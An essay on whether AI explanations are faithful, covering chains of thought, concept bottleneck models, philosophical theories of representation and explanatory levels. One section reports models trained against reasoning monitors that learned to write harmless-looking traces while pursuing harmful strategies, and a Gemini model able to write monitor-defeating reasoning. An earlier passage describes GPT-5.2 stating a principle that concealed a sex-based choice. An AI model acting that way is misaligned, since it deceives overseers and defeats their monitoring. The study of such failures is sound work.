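An explanation can be useful even if the answer never depended on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observers were five other language models, and the cases came from seven public datasets. For example, a model might predict heart disease from a description of a patient and explain why. An observer would then predict the model's answer for another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without.

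The measure compares the improvement with the most that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the models' reasoning traces were used instead of the explanations they wrote for users.

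These results are compatible with the failures in hint tests. A trace may omit an unusual hint and still describe well how the model weighs blood pressure or age. The test also doesn't depend on causal use. The experimenters varied whether a model explained itself before or after answering, and an explanation given afterwards can't have affected the answer.

To test whether any sensible explanation of the same answer would help as much, the experimenters replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the paper takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, since an outside model with no access to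 the process that produced the answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the predictive value.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters exchanged the men and women, it swerved. Observers predicted wrongly from the stated principle because the model's choice depended on the sex of the people at risk, which the principle left out.

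### Training that changes written reasoning

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and others, who based part of the reward on the verdict of a system that monitored the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning traces while carrying out harmful strategies.

Such a reward pushes a model to change what it writes in its trace for reasons unrelated to getting the answer right. Finding no sign of a harmful strategy in a trace is therefore weaker evidence that there is none after the training than before it, even if the answers depend on the traces exactly as much.

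Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning so that this monitoring stays useful, according to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often write reasoning that defeats such monitoring when it has a motive, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that the reasoning matters more when a problem is too hard to solve without it. In most hint tests, by contrast, the hint gives away the answer, so the model has nothing to work out.

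A training penalty can make reasoning harder to read even if it doesn't target a particular kind of content. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model tracked coin flips while training penalised long traces. The model began to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. The paper calls this kind of reward "in conflict" with readable reasoning, as distinct from rewards that are neutral towards it or support it. The model may well have relied on every abbreviation, which would make the trace causally important but nearly useless as an explanation.

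### Programs written by an opaque model

Some designs remove the direct route from prompt to answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) uses a language model to translate a question into a program, which a deterministic solver runs. *Logic-LM* uses the same arrangement for logic problems. The solver receives only the program, so the direct effect of the prompt on the answer is zero.

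Suppose a baker makes 24 rolls, sells two thirds of them and gives 3 away. A correct program for the number left is 24 − 24 × 2/3 − 3, and the solver returns 5. Now someone adds a remark to the prompt that the answer is probably 8, and the model writes 24 − 24 × 2/3 instead. The solver returns 8, and the remark has affected the answer only by changing the program.

It is also clear which property of the program determines the answer, because the solver carries out the operations in a known order and ignores everything else. If the model adds a comment that the program subtracts the rolls given away, the comment has no effect, and anyone who knows the programming language can see that it is false. If a model wrote "36 + 59" as a program, the solver would add the numbers by a procedure that people can inspect, whatever mixture of calculation and lookup the model itself would have used.

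The solver's output doesn't show why the model left out the three rolls. The model may have misread the question, or it may have settled on 8 because of the remark and then written a program that produces 8. Running the question again without the remark would help distinguish these possibilities. If the missing step came back, the experimenter would know that the remark made the difference, but not how the network turned it into a shorter program. In this case, a reader can still find the mistake by comparing the program with the question.

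## Does a wrong name make the explanation false?

A solver follows fixed rules, so a minus sign in its program means subtraction, whatever the model that wrote the program was doing. No such rules fix the meaning of a concept score. The detector outputs a number, which readers interpret by the name someone gave it.

Suppose a score named "curved beak" actually tracks the species, as evidence from the bird benchmark suggests many scores partly do. It stays at 0.9 for a hawk even when someone edits the photograph to straighten the beak, but it is only 0.1 for a parrot, whose beak is strongly curved. The model labels the edited photograph "hawk", and the screen shows the high "curved beak" score as the reason. Changing the score by hand confirms that the label depends on it.

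### False, misnamed or mistaken

Most people would take the screen to mean that the model found a curved beak and used it to classify the bird. If that is what the explanation claims, it is false, because the beak had no effect on the score. It is also unfaithful, because it misdescribes how the model got from the photograph to the label. Subramanian and colleagues judged module networks this way, requiring each module to do what its name describes.

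The name could also be just a tag, like a file name. The explanation then means only that the label was "hawk" because variable 17 had the value 0.9. That is true and faithful, even though the tag is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg would count it as faithful but misaligned with what people expect. But a reader learns nothing about the bird from it, as with a module renamed "module 1".

On a more generous reading, the score does represent beaks but is wrong about these two birds. If a hiker runs from a coil of rope because she thinks it is a snake, her belief correctly explains why she runs, even though there is no snake. Similarly, the model could have chosen the label "hawk" because it represented a straight beak as curved. The explanation would then be true and faithful, and it would point to a specific error in the detector.

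But the hiker has other connections to snakes. She has seen pictures of them and can usually tell them from ropes. If a score follows the species in every photograph, it isn't obvious what would make it an inaccurate score for beaks rather than an accurate score for something else.

### Wishful mnemonics

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against relying on a name to decide what part of a program does. He criticised researchers for using names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics because they describe what the author hopes the part does. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He says the researcher should call it "G0034"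 instead and see if anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott renamed the second symbol G1073 and remarked that the link now "looks much more dubious". The programs contained nothing about happiness except the English word.

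The same test works on the invented hawk model from earlier, whose label head becomes:

hawk score = 3 × G0034 + 1 × G0035 − 2

Everything experimenters learned by changing the scores is still true. But nobody would guess from this formula that straightening a beak should matter. That expectation came entirely from the name, so it needs separate evidence.

The names in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) are better supported than those in the programs McDermott criticised, because its detector learned from thousands of annotated photographs, which connect the score to people's judgements about beaks. The quality of that connection depends on the annotations, and class-level labels connect the score only to the usual beak of each species.

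Mitchell extends the warning about wishful names to benchmarks named after a general ability, such as reading comprehension, when models can score well on them by learning statistical shortcuts. The same objection can be made against "concept accuracy" on the bird benchmark, because a model can score well by recognising species.

The words in a chain of thought can't be renamed in this way without changing the model's behaviour, because they are also the model's input, whereas a CBM's concept names are only displayed to the user.

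### What could make a score about beaks

Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and they disagree about what determines it. Their accounts imply different answers about what the beak score represents.

Fred Dretske's account starts from information. In the strict sense, a state carries the information that something is true if that thing is certain to be true given the state. A score of 0.9 that occurs for all hawks and no other birds carries the information that the bird is a hawk. It doesn't carry the information that the pictured beak is curved, because it also occurs when the beak is straight.

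An account based only on information has trouble explaining mistakes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as always true, whereas a representation can be false because it is meant to represent something. By this standard, the score of 0.9 for the edited hawk is accurate information about the species, so the score has the wrong name but is not a mistake. Dretske himself later introduced functions to allow for error.

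Teleological accounts are based on what a state is supposed to do, given the evolution or learning that shaped it. Karen Neander emphasises the part that produces the state. In a CBM, that part is the detector, and training kept the changes to it that reduced the loss. If these changes made it respond to cues to the species, then responding to those cues is arguably its function, and it worked properly on the edited hawk.

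Ruth Millikan emphasises the part that uses the state, which here is the label head. The score's content is then roughly what has to be true for the head's use of it to succeed in the normal way. A head trained jointly with the detector succeeds whenever the score correlates with the species, whatever the beak looks like. A head trained independently learned its rule from human annotations of beaks. If those annotations described each photograph, the score the head uses is arguably about the pictured beak, and the detector gives it a wrong value. So the same detector could have the wrong name in one model and the right name but a wrong output in another. Neander and Millikan developed their accounts mainly for living things, though, and others might apply them to CBMs differently.

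On conceptual role accounts, what a state means depends on what it does within the system. A high beak score makes "hawk" and "eagle" more likely and "sparrow" less likely, much as seeing a curved beak would change a birdwatcher's guess. This supports the name "curved beak", but the score would keep the same role in the label head if a random-number generator replaced the detector. A role confined to the model therefore isn't enough to connect the score to beaks in the world.

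The developers' intentions are another candidate. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents a dialogue about SkinVision, a program that helps doctors assess skin. One argument in it is that the program's words get their meaning from its programmers, who could have had it display a graph instead. But if programmers can give an output any meaning they like, they could make the same program print "Suspect is guilty of second degree murder", and the output would then be a verdict on a suspect. Intentions can explain why the words on a screen have their meaning, but they don't make the variable behind the words respond to a murder or a beak.

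### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a way to test claims about representation without first choosing among these accounts. She takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into experiments on language models. Like a CBM, these models have an upstream part that turns the input into activations and a downstream part that turns the activations into an output. Under the three conditions, the activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the activations can misrepresent the property.

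| Criterion | Harding's test |
|---|---|
| Information | A classifier trained on the activations can predict the property for new inputs |
| Use | Removing information about the property, and nothing else, makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Correcting the information about the property, and changing nothing else, makes the output better in the expected way |

In one of her examples of use, a model has to choose a verb after "the man with the children". It gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities move to "was" and "were" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

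To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to represent it as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Setting a concept score by hand comes closest to testing whether the head uses the concept. It shows that the predicted label depends on the score, but not that the head uses information about beaks.

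Suppose the hawk model processes photographs of 50 hawks, 10 parrots and 40 sparrows, and gives every hawk a score of 0.9 and every other bird 0.1. Only the hawks and parrots have curved beaks. Someone who guesses "curved" when the score is above 0.5 and "not curved" otherwise will guess correctly for 90 of the 100 birds, compared with 60 for someone who guesses "curved" every time. So the score carries information about beaks.

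Lowering a hawk's score to 0.1 changes its label, so the head also uses the score. But this removes the information about both beaks and species. No change to this one number could remove the beak information and keep the species information, because the score carries information about beaks only by separating hawks from other birds. Harding accepts that when properties are this closely correlated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Interface faithfulness therefore shows only that the head uses the score, not what the score represents.

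Correcting the score tests the name more directly. Say a parrot has a beak score of 0.1 and a talon score of 0.2. The result is 0.3 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.5, so the model correctly classifies the parrot as not a hawk. Correcting the beak score to 0.9 gives 2.7 + 0.2 − 2 = 0.9, so the model classifies the parrot as a hawk. The correction made the output worse, but it should have made it better if the score had misrepresented the beak.

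This result isn't decisive, because a head with only two scores could confuse parrots with hawks even if the detector were perfect. A fairer test would use a head with many scores and check whether corrections usually help. It would also need correct values for each photograph, because a "correction" based on class-level labels gives the head the species' typical attributes. Better predictions would then not be evidence that the score represents the beak in the photograph.

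*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes conditions on information and use that are close to Harding's, but leaves out the one on misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should help explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for whether something is a representation doesn't need to mention error. This may be right for deciding whether a network has representations at all. But when a score has already been named "beak", we need the possibility of error to distinguish a beak detector that makes mistakes from a score that doesn't represent beaks.

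*Use and usability* (2026) argues that information alone does not allow for misrepresentation, but that misrepresentation becomes possible once we assume a task, or a format in which other parts of the system can use the information. For example, if the only usable information is what a linear classifier can extract, even the best such classifier will make some errors, and these may count as misrepresentations. A CBM with a linear label head has both a task and a format, so its scores can be wrong about something, but this doesn't settle whether they are wrong about beaks.

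### Names attached after training

In the original CBMs, the names come first and the detector learns to fit them. If the score and the name don't match, the natural response is to retrain the detector. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, so a name is a hypothesis about a variable that already exists.

The method starts with an image or language network that no longer changes. A sparse autoencoder, trained to rewrite the network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large pool, supplies thousands of unnamed features. A separate black-box classifier acts as the teacher for a new model built from these features. In each round, the method finds inputs where the new model's predictions differ most from the teacher's. It then adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference, chosen from those in the parts of the inputs that affect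 the teacher's predictions but not yet the new model's. On one set of photographs, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

The last step is naming the features. An automated agent called MAIA proposes names after running experiments, such as editing an image to find out whether a feature responds to colour or shape. These experiments are impractical for thousands of features but practical for a few dozen. Because they change the input, they give better evidence for a name than changing the score would.

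For text, Stammer and colleagues measured how well descriptions fit the features. One language model described a feature from the documents that activated it most. A second model, given only the description, predicted how strongly the feature would respond to new documents. The description score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. One kind of teacher was a small trained classifier, and the other took its answers directly from a language model's next-word probabilities.

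| Task | Teacher | Features used | Description score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Trained classifier | 94 | 0.47 | 90.4% |
| News topics | Next-word probabilities | 30 | 0.09 | 70.5% |
| Sentences in medical abstracts | Trained classifier | 100 | 0.53 | 76.0% |
| Sentences in medical abstracts | Next-word probabilities | 23 | 0.15 | 43.8% |

A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in a feature's response. Some of the remaining variation may be due to errors by the model making the predictions. In the second row, the descriptions were almost useless for predicting the features' responses, yet the classifier still got 70.5% of the topics right, and its predictions depended on its features just as directly as in the first row. A reader given those descriptions would have known the correct weights but almost nothing about what the weighted features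 represented.

Stammer and colleagues separate faithfulness from correctness. Their method selects a feature because it reduces disagreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the new model will reproduce it. Being faithful to the teacher is also different from having an output that depends on the new model's own features. They note that their experiments did not require people to check the names, and they recommend such checks before anyone uses the models for important decisions.

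A correct name doesn't make a feature a good reason, either. If the hawk model's first variable were renamed "open sky", the explanation would be accurate, but the model would still classify birds by their background. Stammer and colleagues make this point about their own features and suggest that a short list of names makes such shortcuts easier for people to notice.

### When a better name helps

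If the score followed the sky, changing the variable's name to "open sky" would repair the explanation. This wouldn't improve the model, but readers would know what scores to expect on other photographs and could see what was wrong with the model. The new name would need the same kind of evidence as the old one, including results from photographs in which the sky changes and the bird does not.

If the score follows the species, the accurate name may be "looks like a hawk". The explanation is then that the model called the bird a hawk because it looked like one, which is true but tells the reader almost nothing, because the detector has already done the classification that the explanation was supposed to account for. The name "curved beak" seemed more informative only because it wrongly implied that the detector was responding to the beak's shape.

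Stammer and colleagues argue that a concept closely tied to the label isn't automatically a shortcut for finer ones. If the classes really differ in some broad way, a broad concept is enough. That is a reasonable defence of the model's predictions, but a concept is less useful as an explanation the closer it comes to restating the label.

Sometimes no short name will be accurate. A score might respond to sky in some photographs and to a pale breast or the outline of a wing in others, so only a long list would describe it. Harding expects some properties in language models to be "alien", with no obvious counterpart among existing human concepts. Developers can show inputs that produce high scores, but readers then have to guess what those inputs have in common.

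Adding a concept may help more than renaming the existing ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a flatworlder who navigates by distance to the North and South Poles and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. Both names are accurate, but the flatworlder needs the concept of depth to understand how the two distances are related.

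Parisini and colleagues call this frustration and give a test for it. Let Z be the similarity between two named concepts inside a model, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarities between each of them and an unnamed feature. The three are frustrated if:

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For example, suppose Z is −0.6, S₁ is −0.5 and S₂ is −0.4. The two named concepts oppose each other, but both also oppose the unnamed feature, which would normally make them similar. The product of S₁ and S₂ is 0.2, which is positive while Z is negative, and its size measures how strong the frustration is.

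The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the model's prediction, especially when the model is close to undecided. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, frustration was significantly higher for the round Earth with the weighted measure (p = 0.005) but not with ordinary geometric similarity (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also report detecting frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the concepts it already had.

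The simulations were a favourable case because the researchers had built depth into the data and knew what it was. In a real network, the method can identify an unnamed feature that disturbs the relations between named ones, but people still have to work out what that feature responds to. If they can't, an explanation can give the feature's weight and show examples, much as McDermott would have done with G0034.

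## Can an explanation be complete at one level while its components stay opaque?

If a score named "curved beak" does track curved beaks, a reader knows what the score represents and how the label depends on it, but not how the detector computes the score from pixels. Similarly, psychologists have long explained how people remember lists or read words without knowing how neurons do these things, and several philosophers have argued that such accounts can be complete as psychological explanations.

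### Capacities and black boxes

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a system that processes information needs three levels of description. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds prices because addition gives the right total for a basket of goods. Its algorithm might add the digits from right to left and carry, and its machinery might be toothed wheels or a chip. If a shop replaced the wheels with a chip that followed the same steps, the algorithmic explanation of the register's totals would still hold.

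All three descriptions apply to the same machine. As Povich notes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Marr's levels are best understood as levels of description or abstraction, and they arguably aren't related as cause and effect or as part and whole.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described how to explain a system's capacity by breaking it into simpler ones and showing how they add up to the original when exercised in an organised way. A workshop's capacity to make lamps might break down into bending stands, wiring sockets and assembling the pieces in the right order. This can be a good explanation even if it leaves out how the electrician wires a socket. Cummins thought an analysis explains more if the smaller capacities are much simpler than the original and different in kind from it.

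A concept bottleneck model (CBM) seems to fit this pattern. Its capacity to identify 200 species breaks down into 112 capacities to recognise attributes, plus the capacity to weight and add the scores. Detecting a curved beak is presumably simpler than identifying a species. But if the detector detects a curved beak by recognising the species, its capacity is no simpler than the original one, and the analysis fails Cummins's test whether or not anyone understands the detector.

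Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, described explanations of the mind as built from intentional black boxes. We know these boxes only by their inputs and outputs, which have to make sense when we interpret them as meaning something. One box might take in chess positions and output sensible moves. A psychologist could explain it by finding two smaller boxes inside, one that lists the legal moves and another that rates them, and showing how the messages between them produce a move. How the smaller boxes work is a further question. Haugeland held that this style of explanation differs from that of mathematical physics, and that it allows reduction but does not require it.

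In *Semantic engines* (1981), Haugeland gave a reason why the material of such a system need not matter. In a game where pegs jump over one another, all that matters is which holes are full and which jumps the rules allow. Players could replace the pegs with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board, and it would be essentially the same game. Likewise, we can explain a chess computer's moves in terms of the rules it follows and its internal reasoning.

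Haugeland's account allows an intentional black box to stay closed, but only if its outputs make sense under their interpretation. The detector in the invented hawk model fails this condition under its current name, "curved beak", because it gives 0.88 when the beak is a blur. That output would make sense if the detector were interpreted as detecting sky.

### Conditional irrelevance

Marr, Cummins and Haugeland all leave out details that they take not to matter at the level in question. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a condition for when such details really don't matter. Let E be the outcome to explain, X a set of upper-level variables and Y a set of lower-level ones. Then Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if three things are true:

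1. Some interventions on each variable in X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. Once the values of X are fixed, no intervention on Y that is consistent with those values changes E.

Woodward's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade. The exact shade matters, because changing a scarlet target to cyan stops the pecking. But once we know the target is red, it makes no difference whether it is scarlet or maroon. A gas nearly meets the same condition. Given its temperature and other large-scale properties, almost any rearrangement of its molecules would leave its large-scale behaviour unchanged.

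Woodward calls the upper-level explanation autonomous when the condition holds. Autonomy is relative to a particular outcome. If the pigeon pecked harder at brighter shades and we wanted to explain how hard it pecked, the shade would matter even among red targets.

Woodward requires that every lower-level variation that leaves the upper-level variables unchanged also leave the outcome unchanged. This is stronger than a common philosophical defence of upper-level explanations, which is that different lower-level states can give the same upper-level state, as wheels and chips can both add. Whether Woodward's condition holds depends on the world, not just on what people find convenient. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who remark that if everything were sensitive to microscopic detail, we could not model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks.

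Woodward accepts that the condition often holds only approximately and sometimes fails. Facts about neurons probably make a difference to much of human behaviour even after we fix all the psychological variables. An explanation that uses both kinds of variable would then be better than a purely psychological one.

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, builds on this to argue that autonomy comes in degrees. With A for the outcome, B for an upper-level fact and b for the lower-level fact underneath it, her two conditions are:

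P(A | b) > P(A)

P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B)

The first is that the lower-level fact makes the outcome more likely, as a particular motion of the water molecules makes a kettle more likely to boil. The second is that the lower-level fact adds almost nothing once we know the upper-level fact, which here is that the water has reached 100 °C.

The second condition is approximate because there can be exceptions. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider moves diagonally. Its present position is enough to predict its later position until it hits debris. We can handle such exceptions by adding a background condition, such as that the path is clear, but we may have to study the individual cells to discover which condition we need. Autonomy can also hold for one fact and fail for a related one. Evolutionary biology can explain why European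 robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but according to Robertson, an account of how they navigate needs it.

An upper-level theory may also need a few facts from the level below. Woodward's *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) gives the example of the equations for fluid flow. They work without a description of the molecules, but they need a value for the fluid's viscosity, which comes from the molecular level.

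### Applying the condition to scores and traces

In a strict CBM, let E be the label, X the concept scores, and Y the photograph and everything that happens inside the detector. Intervening on the photograph can change the label, as can intervening on any score with nonzero weight in the label head. Once the scores are fixed, changes to the photograph or the detector no longer affect the label, so all three parts of Woodward's condition hold. The detector is therefore conditionally irrelevant to the question "why this label, given these scores?"

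The condition holds because the label head receives only the scores. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, argues that autonomy can be explained in this way and still be real. For example, the gated channels that let ions through the cell membrane explain why a nerve signal is autonomous from the motions of individual ions.

A user who sees the label "hawk" will usually have a different question and want to know why the model gave that label to this photograph. For that question, the upper-level variables are facts about the picture, such as whether it shows a curved beak and talons, and the lower-level variables are its pixels. The third part of the condition fails for the hawk model, because a new background changes the label even though the beak and talons stay the same.

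If the detector responded to the beak and talons and to nothing else, "Hawk, because of the curved beak" would be autonomous in Woodward's sense, and nobody would need to know how the detector worked. This is the best case for saying that an explanation can be complete while its components stay opaque. An explanation that starts from the photograph doesn't need an account of how the components work, but it does require them to track the features they are supposed to detect.

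A chain of thought usually fails the condition even when the question starts from the trace, because the prompt can also affect the answer without going through the trace. In the soup example, adding the professor's opinion to the prompt raised the probability of answer A by 0.40 with the biased trace, but by only 0.10 with the neutral trace. Someone who accepts Robertson's approximate version might count the second case as partly autonomous, but hardly the first. When a solver receives only a program and computes the answer from it, the prompt can affect the answer only through the program, so the condition holds exactly.

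Closing the direct route isn't enough if the explanation cites what the trace means. Many strings of words can express the same argument, so the meaning of a trace is a coarser description of its text. The meaning explains the answer autonomously only if rewording the trace without changing its meaning leaves the answer unchanged. A solver meets this requirement for programs, since it returns the same number if someone renames the variables. Experimenters would have to try paraphrases to find out whether a language model meets it.

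### The last hidden layer

Screening off can't be what makes an interface layer explanatory, because ordinary networks have it too. In an image classifier, the last hidden layer is the list of numbers from which the network computes its output. If h(x) is that list for photograph x, the prediction is:

y = f(h(x))

This has the same form as a CBM. Once the numbers in the last layer are fixed, changing the photograph doesn't change the prediction. The same is true of a language model's final hidden state at the last position. Once that state is fixed, changing the prompt or trace doesn't change the probabilities for the next token.

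The label head doesn't have to be complicated either. ResNet50, a common image network, reduces an image to 2,048 numbers, which a single linear layer turns into class scores. We could therefore explain the label "hawk" by the high value and large weight of unit 1,204, and an experimenter could confirm this by changing the value. This explanation would be just as faithful as one from a CBM, yet people call ResNet50 a black box.

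A simple head does contribute something to an explanation. Woodward holds that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. A short formula does this much better than a deep network would. But it only covers changes in the variables it contains, and hardly anyone wants to know what would happen if an opaque variable such as unit 1,204 changed.

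Having fewer variables also helps, since 112 numbers are easier to survey than 2,048. But this can't be the main difference, because 112 random combinations of the hidden units would be no more informative than the original 2,048. Robertson and Wilson similarly argue in *Levels of Explanation* (2024) that dropping decimal places makes a description of a system coarser but not more enlightening. They say that finding a real level of explanation means identifying a distinct class of questions to ask about the phenomenon.

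Names let users ask those questions. If a score represents the beak, a user can ask whether a bird with a straight beak would have received the same label, and use the formula to work out the answer. If the score named for the beak actually represents the sky, the formula will give the wrong answer. A CBM therefore differs from an ordinary network mainly in having named scores, and the names are useful only to the extent that the scores track the concepts they are named after.

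### Levels and stages

Some of the trouble comes from applying an argument about levels to stages in a process. Temperature and molecular motion are two descriptions of the same water at the same time, whereas a photograph and a concept score are different things, and the first causes the second.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives a test for whether two explanations are at different levels or cite earlier and later causes in one chain. Variables are distinct if every combination of their values is logically and metaphysically possible. The state of a road and the mood of a driver are distinct, because an angry driver could be on a wet road or a dry one. Variables are constrained if some combinations are impossible. For example, a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30 mph. Two explanations cite constrained variables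 if they are at different levels, and distinct variables if they cite earlier and later causes.

By this test, an interface layer is a stage in the computation, because an experimenter can keep the photograph as it is and set the beak score to 0.1, or keep the score at 0.9 and change the photograph. By contrast, nobody can set water's temperature to 20 °C while keeping its molecules moving as they do in boiling water.

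Robertson compares causal chains, in which the nearest cause screens off more distant ones, with relations between levels, in which the upper-level fact screens off the lower-level fact it rests on. The two are easy to confuse because they share this pattern of independence. When a visitor rings a doorbell, the current in the wire screens off the finger on the button. But the current isn't a higher-level description of the finger, and someone who asks why the bell rang probably wants to hear about the visitor.

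The two explanations also leave out different things. The many possible motions of the molecules are just different ways for water to be at 100 °C, so an explanation that ignores them leaves out only detail. But an explanation of the 0.9 beak score that ignores the sky in the photograph leaves out something that caused the score.

CBMs and chains of thought involve both kinds of relation:

| Pair | Relation |
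|---|---|
| Photograph and concept score | Earlier and later stage |
| Concept score and label | Earlier and later stage |
| Curved beak in the photograph and its pixels | Coarse and fine description |
| Detector and the units inside it | Whole and parts |
| Trace and answer | Earlier and later stage |
| Meaning of the trace and its exact wording | Coarse and fine description |

Interventions on the layer test how stages relate to each other, but the claim that a detector's inner workings don't matter is about how a whole relates to its parts. Povich draws a corresponding distinction between causal explanations, which go backward to earlier events, and mechanistic explanations, which go down to the parts. Intervening on a score shows its effects, so it reveals neither what caused the score nor how the detector's parts produced it.

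### Are high-level explanations ever better?

Even where the levels are real, philosophers disagree about whether the upper-level explanation has any advantage beyond convenience. Woodward, an interventionist, holds that explanations identify which interventions would have changed the outcome, and that an explanation is better the more of these what-if questions it answers. Franklin-Hall objected that, by this standard, the more detailed explanation should always be better.

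Interventionists had replied that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with just enough detail. This would favour "the target was red" over "the target was scarlet". Franklin-Hall argued that this requirement either doesn't determine which level to use or selects a bad one. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, passes the formal test for proportionality because the pigeon pecks at one and not at the other, even though the variable is very specific. Interventionists could rule it out by demanding that a variable cover every possibility. But then the best explanation of the pecking would be that the pigeon saw a red target, received food, felt a tickle or had its cerebellum stimulated, from which a reader would learn almost nothing about what happened.

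The hawk model has a variable of the same kind. Let V be 1 whenever 3 × (curved beak) + (talons) is greater than 2, and 0 otherwise. The label is "hawk" exactly when V is 1, and V screens off the label from everything else in the model. Explaining the label by saying that V was 1 does little more than repeat the label.

Woodward accepted that his earlier definition of proportionality was inadequate. Under his new version, the better explanation, other things being equal, is the one that more fully represents how the outcome depends on its causes. The scarlet-and-cyan variable falls short because it leaves out what happens with maroon or blue targets. The long list falls short because it lumps together causes that can vary separately. A blindfold, for example, would block the effect of a red target but not the effect of a tickle. For the same reason, an explanation that cites V is worse than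 one that gives the beak and talon scores separately. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, adds that a moderately abstract explanation is specific enough to identify which factors someone could have changed to get a different outcome.

Woodward claims that an upper-level explanation is no worse than a complete lower-level one when the lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant, but he did not try to show that it is better. In his view, a table that listed every shade and whether the pigeon pecked at it would be as good as the word "red". Blanchard isn't entirely convinced and is inclined to prefer "red". Woodward also claims that the upper-level explanation is often the only one anybody can produce. For example, nobody has derived stock prices from particle physics, and Richard Feynman, who helped create the theory that governs electrons, still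 said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred.

This second point is less helpful for neural networks. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on a photograph and print every calculation from the pixels to the label. No person could follow the printout, but Woodward says a derivation can count as exhibited even if humans can't follow it. The interface explanation therefore has a rival, and the case for it has to rest on conditional irrelevance, which a strict CBM guarantees only for questions that start from the scores.

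### Must explanations be deepened?

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a fully adequate explanation must reach down to fundamental physics, a view that Potochnik describes and argues against in *Explanation and Understanding*. Strevens distinguishes two ways to extend an explanation. Elongation traces the causes further back in time. He considers it a kind of ideal, but thinks people can fully understand an event without it. Deepening shows how the laws in the explanation follow from lower-level processes, and he considers it compulsory.

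Biologists often leave such processes out. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model, describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall, but not how any predator catches its food. Strevens allows this within an explanatory framework, a state of affairs that the explanation takes as given. If someone asks why a man survived, given that he had swallowed poison, the answer may be that he took an antidote. Similarly, the equations can explain why the number of hares fell, given that lynxes eat them. But Strevens regards explanations that need a framework as inferior to deep ones.

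One of his reasons is the problem Franklin-Hall raised with her long list. A theory of explanation has to exclude causes that merely string together unrelated possibilities. Strevens excludes them by requiring the processes an explanation covers to be similar in their fundamental physics. Predation fails this requirement, since a spider and a lynx have little in common physically. He says he doesn't see how to exclude the lists and still admit black boxes without a framework.

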